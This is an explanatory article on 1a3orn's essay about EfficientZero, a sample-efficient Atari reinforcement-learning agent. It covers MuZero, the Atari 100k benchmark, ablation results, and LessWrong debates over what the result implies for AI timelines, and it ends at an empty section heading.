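# 1a3orn's "EfficientZero: How It Works" and sample efficiency as evidence on AI timelines

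## Learning to play Atari before November 2021

EfficientZero is a computer program that learns to play video games from very little practice. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that EfficientZero's median score on 26 Atari games passed the human reference score after about two hours of play on each. In November 2021 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, published *EfficientZero: How It Works*, an essay explaining the algorithm to programmers who do not follow the field closely. Many readers treated EfficientZero's result as evidence about AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will match or exceed people across most intellectual work. They did so because of its sample efficiency, which is how well a system performs after a given, usually small, amount of experience. Earlier programs had needed far more play than people do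 to learn Atari games, and sceptics of deep learning often cited the gap.

### The vocabulary, with Pong as the example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. The program is called the agent, and the game it plays is its environment. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent controls one of two paddles. At each step it receives an observation, which is the picture on the screen, and a reward, which is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 otherwise. The agent then chooses an action: move up, move down or stay. A single picture does not show which way the ball is travelling, so researchers usually stack several recent frames and treat the stack as the state.

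A good agent has to maximise more than the next reward. Its target is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting slightly less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. A policy, $\pi$, is whatever rule picks the actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The state-value and the action-value are expected returns under a given policy:

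$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t=s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a].$$

Suppose the ball is heading for the bottom corner and the paddle is near the top. The state-value is low for a clumsy policy and higher for one quick enough to reach the ball. The action-value also depends on the move, and is higher for "down" than for "up".

An agent that has the action-values of the best possible policy can choose the action with the highest value. State-values alone are not enough, because the agent also needs a model, which is a function that predicts the state each action leads to. Agents that learn or are given a model are called model-based, and the rest are called model-free.

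### How much play the early programs needed

DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, is model-free. Its neural network takes in frames from the game and estimates the action-value of every available move. Training pushes each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next move, as estimated by an earlier copy of the network. Information about a point won or lost therefore spreads backwards gradually, from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it.

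The method reached roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 Atari games, but it used 200 million video frames per game, which Ye and colleagues convert to around 925 hours of play. Its successors scored higher, but most used even more data. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) report in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* that the leading Atari agents of the time used 10 to 50 years of experience per game, and that OpenAI Five, which played the strategy game Dota 2, used 45,000 years. Collecting this much experience is feasible in a simulator that runs faster than real time, but not with most robots or patients.

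### Atari 100k

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) asked in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* how people learn these games so quickly. They tested one partial answer, that people can predict what their actions will do. Their program, SimPLe, learned to predict the next video frame and then practised inside its own predictions. It took 15.2 million simulated steps and about 100,000 real ones. Other researchers tried different methods with the same number of real steps. The benchmark now known as Atari 100k allows an agent 100,000 environment steps on each of 26 games. The emulator repeats each action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play per game.

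A high score on Atari 100k shows fast learning on games that earlier algorithms could already begin to learn. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games on which SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, did better than chance within the budget. This excluded Montezuma's Revenge, where, as 1a3orn points out, even the first reward is hard to find. More play does not necessarily help. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero scored zero from the standard starting positions after training on 20 billion frames of the game.

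The human reference scores come from players who also had about two hours with each game. To combine games with very different point systems, researchers rescale every result:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6. An agent that scores −5.9 still loses most of its games, but its normalised score is 14.8/35.3, or about 0.42.

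Ye and colleagues list these average scores over the 26 games for earlier agents. They ran MuZero themselves with the small amount of data, and they include DQN, which had 500 times as much, for comparison.

| Agent | Approach | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | practises inside predicted video | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| OTRainbow | Rainbow, retuned for little data | 0.264 | 0.204 |
| CURL | adds an image-comparison task | 0.381 | 0.175 |
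| DrQ | trains on randomly altered images | 0.357 | 0.268 |
| MuZero | plans with a learned model | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR | predicts its own future representations | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| DQN, 200 million frames | model-free, no data limit | 2.20 | 0.959 |

The best of the small-budget agents was SPR (self-predictive representations), from Schwarzer and colleagues. It is a model-free agent that also learns to predict its internal summaries of the next five screens, given its summary of the current screen and the actions that follow. Comparing these predictions with the actual summaries provides a training signal at every step, even when the score does not change. SPR beat the human reference on seven of the 26 games.

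SPR's median of 0.415 deserves some caution. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five Atari 100k agents 100 times each and checked how much the median changed when they drew smaller sets of runs, since most papers report only three to five. SPR's expected median from five runs differed by 0.03 from its expected median from 100 runs, which is over a third of its average improvement on a version of DrQ. The median can also be unaffected by scores of zero on nearly half the games, while a few very high scores can dominate the mean: SPR's normalised score is about 3 on Boxing and about 0.001 on Private Eye. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs. These problems make small gaps between neighbouring agents unreliable, but the broad picture in 2021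 was reasonably safe because none of them puts SPR anywhere near 1.

### MuZero

MuZero descends from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game programs. Those searched through possible future moves, and for that they needed the rules of the game in code. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. It has three networks, which train together as one:

- The representation network $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers: $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
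- The dynamics network $g$ takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction network $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a state-value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

Applying $g$ repeatedly simulates a line of play without carrying it out in the game. SimPLe had to predict every pixel along such a line. MuZero's hidden state needs only enough information to predict reward, value and policy well, not enough to redraw the screen. In Pong, for example, it must represent the ball's path in some form but can leave out the background colour.

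Before each move MuZero runs a tree search (Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, though this version plays no random games to the end). In Atari one search consists of 50 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state and walks down the tree of actions already explored, at every node taking the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far after taking that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $P$ is the probability from the prediction network, and $N$ counts visits. The constant $c$ is about 1.25 for a search this small. The first term favours actions that have led to high values, and the second favours actions with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches an unexplored action, it calls the dynamics and prediction networks once, adds the new state to the tree, and passes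 the predicted rewards and value back up the path to update the averages.

Suppose that early in training the prediction network gives "up", "stay" and "down" a probability of one third each while the ball heads for the bottom corner. Simulations that begin with "up" or "stay" lead to predicted losses, so later simulations mostly begin with "down". If the final visit counts are 5, 7 and 38, the search policy is 0.10, 0.14 and 0.76, which is better than the original even split. 1a3orn describes the search as a way to make the network's outputs agree with one another. Here the network already predicted a loss after "up", but its policy still gave "up" a third. On this view the search adds no knowledge of the game, and with a badly wrong model it would produce a policy that agrees with the network's other outputs but plays badly.

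MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. It computes the hidden state at some moment $t$, runs the dynamics network forward for $K=5$ steps using the actions that the agent really took, and compares the outputs at each step with three targets. The reward target $u$ is the reward that the game gave. The policy target $\pi$ is the distribution of visits from the tree search. For the value, the target is a chain of $n$ real rewards with an estimate at the end:

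$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

where $\nu_{t+n}$ is the average value at the root of the search $n$ steps later. Ending the chain with an estimate, known as bootstrapping, saves waiting for the end of the game. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up the three kinds of error:

$$\text{loss}_t=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{r}(r^k, u_{t+k})}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell_{v}(v^k, z_{t+k})}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell_{p}(p^k, \pi_{t+k})}_{\text{policy}}$$

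Each $\ell$ measures how far a prediction falls from its target. (The 2019 version also includes a small penalty on large network weights.) At first everything is random, but the network still learns something about rewards from random play. The search then uses the network's predictions to produce a better policy, which leads to better games and better targets, and the cycle repeats.

The search seems to provide a strong training signal. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with ordinary Q-learning on Ms. Pac-Man, keeping the network size and amount of training the same, the agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. More search during play raised Atari scores only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was not accurate enough for longer searches to be useful.

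Standard MuZero still needed a lot of data. In the same 2019 paper, DeepMind introduced Reanalyse, a variant that uses more computation to learn from less play. Reanalyse goes back to stored observations and runs the tree search again with the current network, whereas many agents that reuse old experience keep the old training targets. When it revisits a position it handled badly in the first hour of play, the agent can therefore train on the policy that a much better agent would choose there. In the 2019 version, these fresh policies served as targets for 80% of updates, and training drew on each stored state 20 times as often as in standard MuZero. With 200 million frames per game, Reanalyse reached a median of 731% of the human reference over 57 games, against 431% for the best earlier agent at that budget.

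Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, then showed that the share of reanalysed data can be adjusted to suit the data budget. With total computation fixed and 99.5% of targets from stored play, the agent reached a median score of 127% with 20 million frames per game, a tenth of DQN's data but still 50 times the Atari 100k allowance. The refreshed policy target depends only on the state, but the value target still contains rewards that followed from the old agent's actions, which the current agent might never take. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues found this mismatch harmless on balance at their data budgets. In the run by Ye and colleagues at 400,000 frames, MuZero with Reanalyse scored 0.227, well behind SPR.

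### Slow learning as an argument about AI

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known statement of the case against such systems. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn rich models of the world from very little experience, and that deep networks trained on huge datasets may be solving the same problems in a different and less flexible way. They wanted machines to have causal models, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to recombine old knowledge and to learn how to learn. If they were right that this required going beyond the engineering trends of the time, a superhuman Atari score after 925 hours gave forecasters little reason to change their timelines for general intelligence.

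The weak point of the argument is the comparison with people. An adult who picks up a joystick already knows, as Kaiser and colleagues put it, that planes fly, balls roll and bullets destroy things, while DQN starts from random weights. Some of the 500-fold gap must therefore come from prior knowledge, and the comparison cannot show how much comes from the learning algorithm. This matters to a forecast because training on other data first might supply the missing knowledge, but a poor learning algorithm would need new ideas. Lake and colleagues expected future networks to have more structure, either built in or learned from related tasks, and did not claim that neural networks could never acquire the missing ingredients.

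Forecasting surveys made the complaint testable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes a milestone that traces back to the 2016 article: to outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. According to the milestone's description, the original DQN beat professional testers on 47% of games but trained for hundreds of hours. SPR, the record holder in mid-2021, beat humans on 27% of the games it was tested on. It had about six times the milestone's playing time and a more learnable set of games, but it was compared with more practised humans.

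## How EfficientZero works and how 1a3orn explained it

In the essay, 1a3orn focuses on what EfficientZero adds to MuZero and skips the parts it leaves unchanged. 1a3orn also drops the discount factor from the formulas and admits in places to not seeing why a technique works so well. 1a3orn summarizes the algorithm as "MuZero plus SPR" but calls this a slight oversimplification, because EfficientZero makes three large changes to MuZero and only one of them, the consistency loss, comes from SPR.

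Ye and colleagues tested the changes by ablation, which means removing one component, retraining and comparing the scores. The last column shows the number of games on which each version beat the human reference.

| Version | Mean | Median | Games above human (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.904 | 1.160 | 14 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 | 4 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 | 10 |
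| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 | 12 |
| MuZero with Reanalyse | 0.562 | 0.227 | 5 |

### The consistency loss

MuZero learns its model of a game only from rewards, values and policies. Ye and colleagues argue that this is too little when data are scarce. Each reward is a single number, often zero. The value targets are noisy because they depend on the network's own estimates, and the policy targets come from a search that already uses the model. As 1a3orn points out, an agent cannot start learning until it has seen the reward vary. A Pong agent could watch the ball cross the screen many times without getting any training signal about how the ball moves.

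The next screen can supply that signal. After each action there are two ways to obtain the next hidden state. The dynamics network $g$ predicts it from the current state and the action, giving $\hat s_{t+1}$, and the representation network $h$ computes it from the screen that really followed, giving $s_{t+1}$. The two should match. In EfficientZero a hidden state consists of 64 grids of 6 × 6 numbers, 2,304 in all, so each comparison carries far more information than a reward does. The loss is

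$$\ell_c = -\cos\Big(\text{sg}\big[P_1(s_{t+1})\big],\; P_2\big(P_1(\hat s_{t+1})\big)\Big).$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks used only in training, and the cosine is 1 when its two inputs point in the same direction. The symbol sg stands for a stopped gradient, which means that training treats the branch from the real screen as a fixed target and adjusts only the branch with the prediction. Ye and colleagues fixed the real-screen branch because its state is likely to be more accurate. The stopped gradient also helps prevent $h$ from giving every screen the same hidden state, which would make the two branches agree perfectly without the agent learning anything.

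Training applies $g$ five times in a row, using the actions the agent actually took, and makes the comparison at every step. The resulting loss is added to MuZero's losses with a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the policy loss and 0.25 for the value loss. SPR trains a similar predictor but uses it only to improve the agent's summary of the screen, whereas EfficientZero also uses its predictor to plan in the tree search.

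Without the consistency loss, the median score falls from 1.160 to 0.340, below SPR's 0.415, and the Pong score falls from 20.6 to −1.5. Ye and colleagues also shift the screens by a few pixels at random before comparing them, so they checked whether the shifts caused the gain. On eight games, removing the shifts lowered some scores and raised others, while removing the consistency loss lowered all eight.

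To see what the loss changes inside the network, Ye and colleagues froze two agents, one trained with the loss and one without, and used a decoder to turn their hidden states back into screens. The decoder produced good pictures from both agents' states for the current screen, but it produced recognisable pictures from the states that $g$ predicted only for the agent trained with the loss. Ye and colleagues conclude that without the loss, $g$ produces states unlike those that $h$ produces. The predicted states may still have encoded the ball in a form the decoder could not read. Even so, the prediction network has to estimate values from both kinds of state, and a mismatch between them probably makes that harder.

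1a3orn still found the size of the effect puzzling. MuZero's hidden state can leave out irrelevant scenery, but the consistency loss may push the network to use capacity on it. The networks start with random weights, so at first the target is a random summary of the next screen and may contain nothing relevant to the score. 1a3orn could imagine the extra task slowing learning as easily as speeding it up.

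Julian Schrittwieser, the first author of the MuZero paper, replied in the comments that the answer depends on the amount of data. After two hours of play, the network has so many parameters relative to its data that it can easily overfit, learning the details of its few games instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. A second task makes overfitting harder, so it works as regularisation. Schrittwieser expected the benefit to be much smaller at 200 million frames, and possibly negative.

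I find no scores that test this prediction.

The closest evidence is a remark by Ye and colleagues that the loss also speeds up training considerably with more data, but they give no figures. Regularisation also doesn't explain why this particular task helps so much. The task may help partly because it trains $g$ directly, and the search depends on $g$.

### The value prefix

When the search looks several moves ahead, it feeds each predicted state back into $g$, so errors build up. Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Pong rally in which the right-hand player stands still and misses the ball. From the first screen, it is easy to predict that the player will lose the point but very hard to predict on which step. MuZero still tries to predict the reward at each step. 1a3orn compares this to a knife falling towards your hand in the dark, where you need to know that it will hurt in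 the next second or so to react sensibly, but the exact moment hardly matters.

The search does not need the exact moment either, because it adds the rewards along each line of play:

$$Q(s_t,a)=\underbrace{r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}}_{\text{value prefix}}+\gamma^k v_{t+k}.$$

EfficientZero predicts the value prefix as one quantity. An LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, takes in the predicted states in order and outputs the total reward so far after each one. Training corrects this total at every step. Lines of play in the search can be longer than the five steps used in training, so the memory resets every five steps.

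Suppose the ball passes the paddle on the fourth step but the network predicts the miss on the third. The true rewards are 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 and the predicted ones are 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, so two of the five are wrong. Ignoring the discount, the true running totals are 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and the predicted ones are 0, 0, −1, −1, −1. Only one predicted total is wrong, and the total after five steps is correct.

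Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of 100,000 steps of Pong from a half-trained agent. Predicting each reward separately gave lower error on the training data, but the value prefix gave much lower error on the test data. This is consistent with the separate predictions overfitting the timing of individual points.

Removing the value prefix cuts the median to 0.552, so the prefix fairly clearly helps on average. Ye and colleagues suggest that it matters most in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and less in games with frequent ones, such as Qbert. Their scores do not fit this explanation well. Without the prefix, Pong falls only from 20.6 to 16.8, while Qbert falls from 15,458 to 6,360, and Boxing and Crazy Climber improve.

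### The off-policy correction

The old rewards in MuZero's value targets do more harm when an agent has only two hours of experience and must keep reusing games that it played badly. EfficientZero's remedy is to use fewer real rewards from older games:

$$z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\gamma^{i-1}u_{t+i}+\gamma^l\,\nu_{t+l},\qquad l=\max\left(1,\;5-\left\lfloor\frac{\text{age}}{0.3\,T}\right\rfloor\right).$$

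As in MuZero's target, $u$ is a real reward and $\nu$ is a search value, but EfficientZero gets $\nu_{t+l}$ by running a new search with the current network. Age is the number of training steps since the agent collected the data, and $T$ is 200,000 in the first version of the paper. The half-brackets mean rounding down, so $l$ starts at 5 and drops by one for every 60,000 steps of age.

Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is heading for the corner and training has reached step 190,000. The discount factor is about 0.988.

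- A recent game, from step 180,000, has an age of 10,000, so $l=5$. The agent returned the ball and nobody scored in the five steps. If the new search gives a value of 0.6 at the end, the target is $0.988^5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.57$.
- An old game, from step 5,000, has an age of 185,000, so $l=2$. The agent stood still and missed the ball on the fourth step. After two steps the score has not changed and the paddle can still reach the ball. If the new search gives 0.6 there, the target is $0.988^2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.59$.

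If the number of steps were fixed at five, the old game's target would include the lost point. Even if the value after the miss were 0.2, the target would be $-0.988^3 + 0.988^5 \times 0.2 \approx -0.78$, a low value for a position that the current agent can handle. The correction is only partial because $l$ never falls below 2 with these settings, so a mistake in the first two steps still counts.

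Ye and colleagues measured the errors directly in one game, Up N Down, by comparing value targets with the returns a fully trained agent obtained. The correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for data from early in training and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the newest data. Up N Down is a favourable example, since its score falls from 16,096 to 4,897 without the correction, while scores in Pong and Breakout hardly change. In another test on eight games, shortening the run of old rewards seemed to matter more than the new search, which roughly doubles the computation needed to prepare targets from stored play.

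Without the correction, the median is 0.836 (1a3orn's essay has 0.86). 1a3orn thought this change helped the least of the three but had the most convincing explanation. However, removing it lowers the mean as much as removing the value prefix does.

Ye and colleagues also made smaller adjustments. They cut the number of residual blocks, the dynamics network's main building units, from 16 to one, and changed how the search rescales values to lie between 0 and 1. When all the values in a tree lie between 0 and 0.0001, MuZero's rescaling turns a trivial difference into a strong preference, so EfficientZero divides by at least 0.01. The ablations do not cover these adjustments. But the MuZero agent in the table used Ye and colleagues' implementation and the same settings, so the three main changes probably account for most of the gap between it and EfficientZero.

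### Scores and cost

EfficientZero's mean of 1.904 is much higher than its median of 1.160 because the scores are very uneven. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human reference is 30.5 and EfficientZero scored 406.5. In Alien, the three scores are 227.8, 7,127.7 and 1,140.3:

$$\text{Breakout: }\frac{406.5-1.7}{30.5-1.7}\approx 14.1,\qquad \text{Alien: }\frac{1140.3-227.8}{7127.7-227.8}\approx 0.13.$$

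Breakout alone adds 0.54 to the mean, and the other 25 games average about 1.42. EfficientZero reached less than 6% of the human reference on Amidar, Frostbite, Seaquest and Private Eye. SPR scored higher than EfficientZero on seven games, including Kangaroo, where SPR passed the human reference and EfficientZero did not.

The median also has a weakness, because it can move a long way when a couple of games slip below the human reference. With 26 games, it is the average of the two middle scores, which here are Qbert (1.15) and Pong (1.17), and the next game down is Freeway, at 0.74. Removing the off-policy correction reduces the number of games above human level only from 14 to 12, but it lowers the median by 0.32.

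In a later version of the paper, Ye and colleagues report a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. These are averages over three training runs, each tested with 32 random seeds. In the first version, they mention only the 32 seeds, which are test games, not separate training runs. They also shortened training from 220,000 steps to 120,000. The ablation scores stayed the same, so the later table may compare agents that trained for different lengths of time.

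The appendix to the conference paper, in which Ye and colleagues list every run, shows how much the scores depend on luck. The three Asterix runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. Taking the median over the 26 games separately for each run gives about 1.16, 0.91 and 1.09. Because one of the three falls short of the human reference, "about human level" is a safer description of the median than "above human level". The three Qbert runs average 14,449, but the main table has 13,782, and using the higher figure would raise the overall median to about 1.12. None of this threatens EfficientZero's lead over earlier agents. Ye and colleagues also applied the statistical tools of Agarwal and colleagues, and EfficientZero came out clearly ahead on every measure, including the interquartile mean.

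Training took little compute for this kind of agent. Ye and colleagues report seven hours on four GPUs for 100,000 steps of one game, compared with 12 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips for MuZero. If they mean training steps, the longer runs in the first version took about 15 hours.

Ye and colleagues also tested EfficientZero on three simple simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. EfficientZero saw only images, but it roughly matched or beat SAC, a standard algorithm, even when SAC received the exact positions of the objects. EfficientZero's search can only choose from a list of separate actions, so they divided each dimension of movement into five options. Because the number of combinations grows quickly with more joints, they used only tasks with few dimensions.

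### What readers corrected

Ankesh Anand, a co-author of the SPR paper, thought the essay gave too little weight to Reanalyse. Anand summarized EfficientZero as "MuZero ReAnalyse + SPR" and counted the off-policy correction as a second use of Reanalyse. 1a3orn agreed and added a paragraph. Reanalyse was clearly not sufficient on its own, but it supplies nearly all of EfficientZero's policy targets.

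Anand also persuaded 1a3orn to withdraw, in an edit, the essay's suggestion that replacing the consistency loss with contrastive learning would be an easy improvement. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell the true next state from false alternatives, and a DeepMind paper published two days after EfficientZero had found that it worked better in a test of generalisation. Anand replied that the SPR team had tried it on Atari and seen no gain, and suspected that it helped in the DeepMind test because those games generate new levels automatically, which makes the false alternatives more informative.

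Another reader objected to the claim that always choosing the action with the highest optimal action-value is the same as following the optimal policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any fixed choice, so the best policy is random. 1a3orn accepted the point, but it does not affect the account of EfficientZero, because a single player who can observe the full state of a game always has an optimal policy with no randomness.

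The essay also led at least one reader to build the algorithm. *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)*, a LessWrong post from July 2022, describes a version that could balance a pole on a cart but struggled to learn much on Atari in a reasonable time. Its author had only a laptop and a free online service for testing, and could not tell whether the weak Atari results came from a mistake in the code or too little training.

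## What readers inferred about AI timelines, 2021 to early 2023

### Room for improvement without a breakthrough

1a3orn ended *EfficientZero: How It Works* by calling the EfficientZero paper "moderate to strong evidence" that reinforcement learning could improve much further, even without a discovery as important as backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks. EfficientZero made three changes to MuZero, all of which helped and none of which departed radically from existing methods. 1a3orn reasoned that if such changes were rare, a single team would have been unlikely to find three for one paper, so many more probably remained. In a review of the essay in early 2023, 1a3orn still held this view but admitted that it was inevitably subjective.

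The argument probably overstates how easy improvements were to find. SPR had already shown the value of something very like the consistency loss, the most important of the three changes, so Ye and colleagues did not have to discover it. Readers mostly hear about projects that succeed, and they cannot tell from one success how many teams tried similar changes and gained nothing. 1a3orn also suggested that few researchers had taken an interest in sample efficiency, because simulators made it easy to collect billions of frames. If so, the gains may have been easy to find because few people had looked for them, and they would be poor evidence about areas where more researchers work.

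1a3orn inferred that progress on Atari would have to slow down and that researchers would move on to larger tasks, but did not conclude that superintelligence was six years away. EfficientZero came six years after DQN and needed roughly 500 times less data. Another 500-fold gain over the next six years would cut two hours of play to about 14 seconds, which is hardly enough to learn a game's rules.

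### The loss of an argument against deep learning

gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, posted a link to the paper on 2 November 2021 under the title *EfficientZero*, with the remark that some people had used poor sample efficiency on Atari to play down progress in deep reinforcement learning. In the comments gwern gave a fuller case for worry. EfficientZero had reached human-level sample efficiency with about one GPU-day of compute per game. It had also started from random weights, whereas people come to a new game with a lifetime of experience. "Hence, concerning," gwern wrote. The implied next step is that an agent with some of that background knowledge would learn faster still.

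gwern named one major catch, which was that work on sample efficiency usually leaves out games that need long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. But gwern expected a MuZero-style agent to manage these games eventually, by seeking out situations in which its model's predictions were uncertain.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, connected EfficientZero to timelines most directly. Kosoy called poor sample complexity (needing too much data) one of the strongest arguments that deep learning is not enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. EfficientZero weakened that argument, so Kosoy moved significantly towards the view that AGI does not need many more new ideas.

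How far one should agree with Kosoy depends on which version of the argument one had believed. EfficientZero refutes the claim that a neural network cannot learn a moderately complicated visual task from two hours of data. Lake and colleagues' broader complaint was partly that people carry what they learn from one task to the next. EfficientZero provides no evidence on that point, because Ye and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for every game. Kosoy and another commenter, Razied, explained this in the same thread.

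Another LessWrong reader thought EfficientZero had refuted the related argument that AI would need decades to match human data efficiency because researchers had already spent decades trying. The reader suspected that researchers had not tried very hard. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, tentatively agreed. He was puzzled that people who had stressed the gap in data efficiency hardly reacted when it seemed to close.

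One commenter argued that work on language models had delayed AGI by a couple of years. The commenter thought that model-based reinforcement learning was the right path, and that AGI timelines would "collapse" once enough researchers turned to it, because they would quickly solve its remaining problems. The commenter admitted that this view was highly controversial. Ye and colleagues compared EfficientZero only with other reinforcement learning agents, so their results could not show whether work on language models had delayed AGI.

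### How large the jump was

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of danger from advanced AI, asked gwern how much data MuZero would have needed to equal EfficientZero's score. This figure is more useful than the ratio of the two scores, because doubling a score may take twice as much data in one game and twenty times as much in another. Ye and colleagues had not run the experiment, so gwern guessed that MuZero would have needed 3.8 times as much data. The guess came from a chart on which gwern read mean scores of about 50% of the human reference for MuZero and 190% for EfficientZero. gwern assumed that scores were still rising in a straight line as data increased, and divided 190 by 50.

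The exact means that Ye and colleagues report are 0.562 for MuZero with Reanalyse and 1.904 for EfficientZero, which gives a factor of 3.4 on the same assumption. The medians, 0.227 and 1.160, give 5.1. The shape of the learning curve matters more than the choice of average. Suppose that MuZero's score grows as some power $\alpha$ of the amount of data $n$:

$$\text{score}\propto n^{\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{n_{\text{needed}}}{n_{\text{given}}}=\left(\frac{1.904}{0.562}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

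If MuZero's score rises in a straight line with data, then $\alpha=1$ and the factor is 3.4. If MuZero needs four times the data to double its score, then $\alpha=0.5$ and the factor is about 11.5. Atari scores usually rise more slowly as training goes on, so gwern's guess is more likely to be too low than too high. In DeepMind's 2021 tests, MuZero with Reanalyse reached a median of 127% across all 57 games with 50 times the Atari 100k allowance. The 26 games in Atari 100k are easier, so the true factor for their median was probably below 50.

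A second result suggested that the gain extended beyond Atari. In DeepMind's paper on generalisation, Anand and colleagues added similar losses to MuZero and tested it on a different set of games. gwern estimated from a graph that the added losses made MuZero about five times as sample-efficient. John Schulman, who led the development of the widely used model-free algorithm PPO, objected that the agents had trained on only 500 levels of each game, so the scores mainly reflected overfitting. Anand replied that the advantage remained when agents trained on the full range of levels.

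### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden progress

Yudkowsky used gwern's figure in a long-running dispute with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly on the way to AGI, because many people work on anything valuable and leave few large gains for one group to find. Yudkowsky thought large leaps were quite possible. On 3 November 2021 he wrote that EfficientZero, if the result was correct, seemed to falsify Christiano's view. It looked to Yudkowsky like a leap in what he considered the most AGI-like part of the field, on an algorithm that DeepMind had put substantial effort into.

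Christiano found a fourfold gain in sample efficiency believable and not very surprising. By Christiano's rough estimate, MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method of a year earlier, which had been about four times as efficient as the one before, so another fourfold gain would not stand out. Christiano suspected that EfficientZero's true gain was more than fourfold, which would make it "at least possibly surprising".

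Christiano's other reasons concerned how little competition there had been. MuZero had never held the record for learning Atari from small amounts of data, and the previous record-holder, SPR, came from a much smaller academic group. EfficientZero's mean score was 2.7 times SPR's, and its median was 2.8 times SPR's. Christiano thought an academic who knew the area would probably have predicted a large gain from combining SPR's predictions with tree search, and that few had tried it because MuZero was hard to implement. Beth Barnes, another participant, said people had been discussing the idea behind the consistency loss since about 2018, and wondered why DeepMind had not already used it. Christiano said the result would have been more surprising if there had been evidence that DeepMind had seriously tried and failed. In that case, Christiano would have given a new project of similar size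 only a 10% to 20% chance of big progress.

Yudkowsky worried that this defence could excuse almost any leap. If EfficientZero did not count against Christiano's view because few people had worked on the problem, then smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks should not count in its favour. The last step to AGI might also come from a neglected area of research. Christiano agreed that the view assumed it would not. Christiano expected that by the time AI was close to transforming the economy, the relevant research would attract far more investment than language models did in 2021. Christiano offered to bet on this outlook, and would have been very surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

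A fourfold or even tenfold gain on a little-studied benchmark is compatible with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions. The two disagreed mainly about whether the research that leads to AGI will resemble the Atari research of 2021, and EfficientZero's scores are not evidence either way.

The LessWrong user flodorner, who had written a paper on trends in sample efficiency, judged EfficientZero's improvement somewhat larger than expected for the year but not extremely far off the trend. The trend itself was uncertain. gwern pointed out that flodorner's graph mixed agents designed to learn from little data with agents designed only for high scores. flodorner agreed this was a problem and added that researchers had only begun paying more attention to sample efficiency in late 2019, which left about two years of relevant history.

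### Whether imagined practice should count

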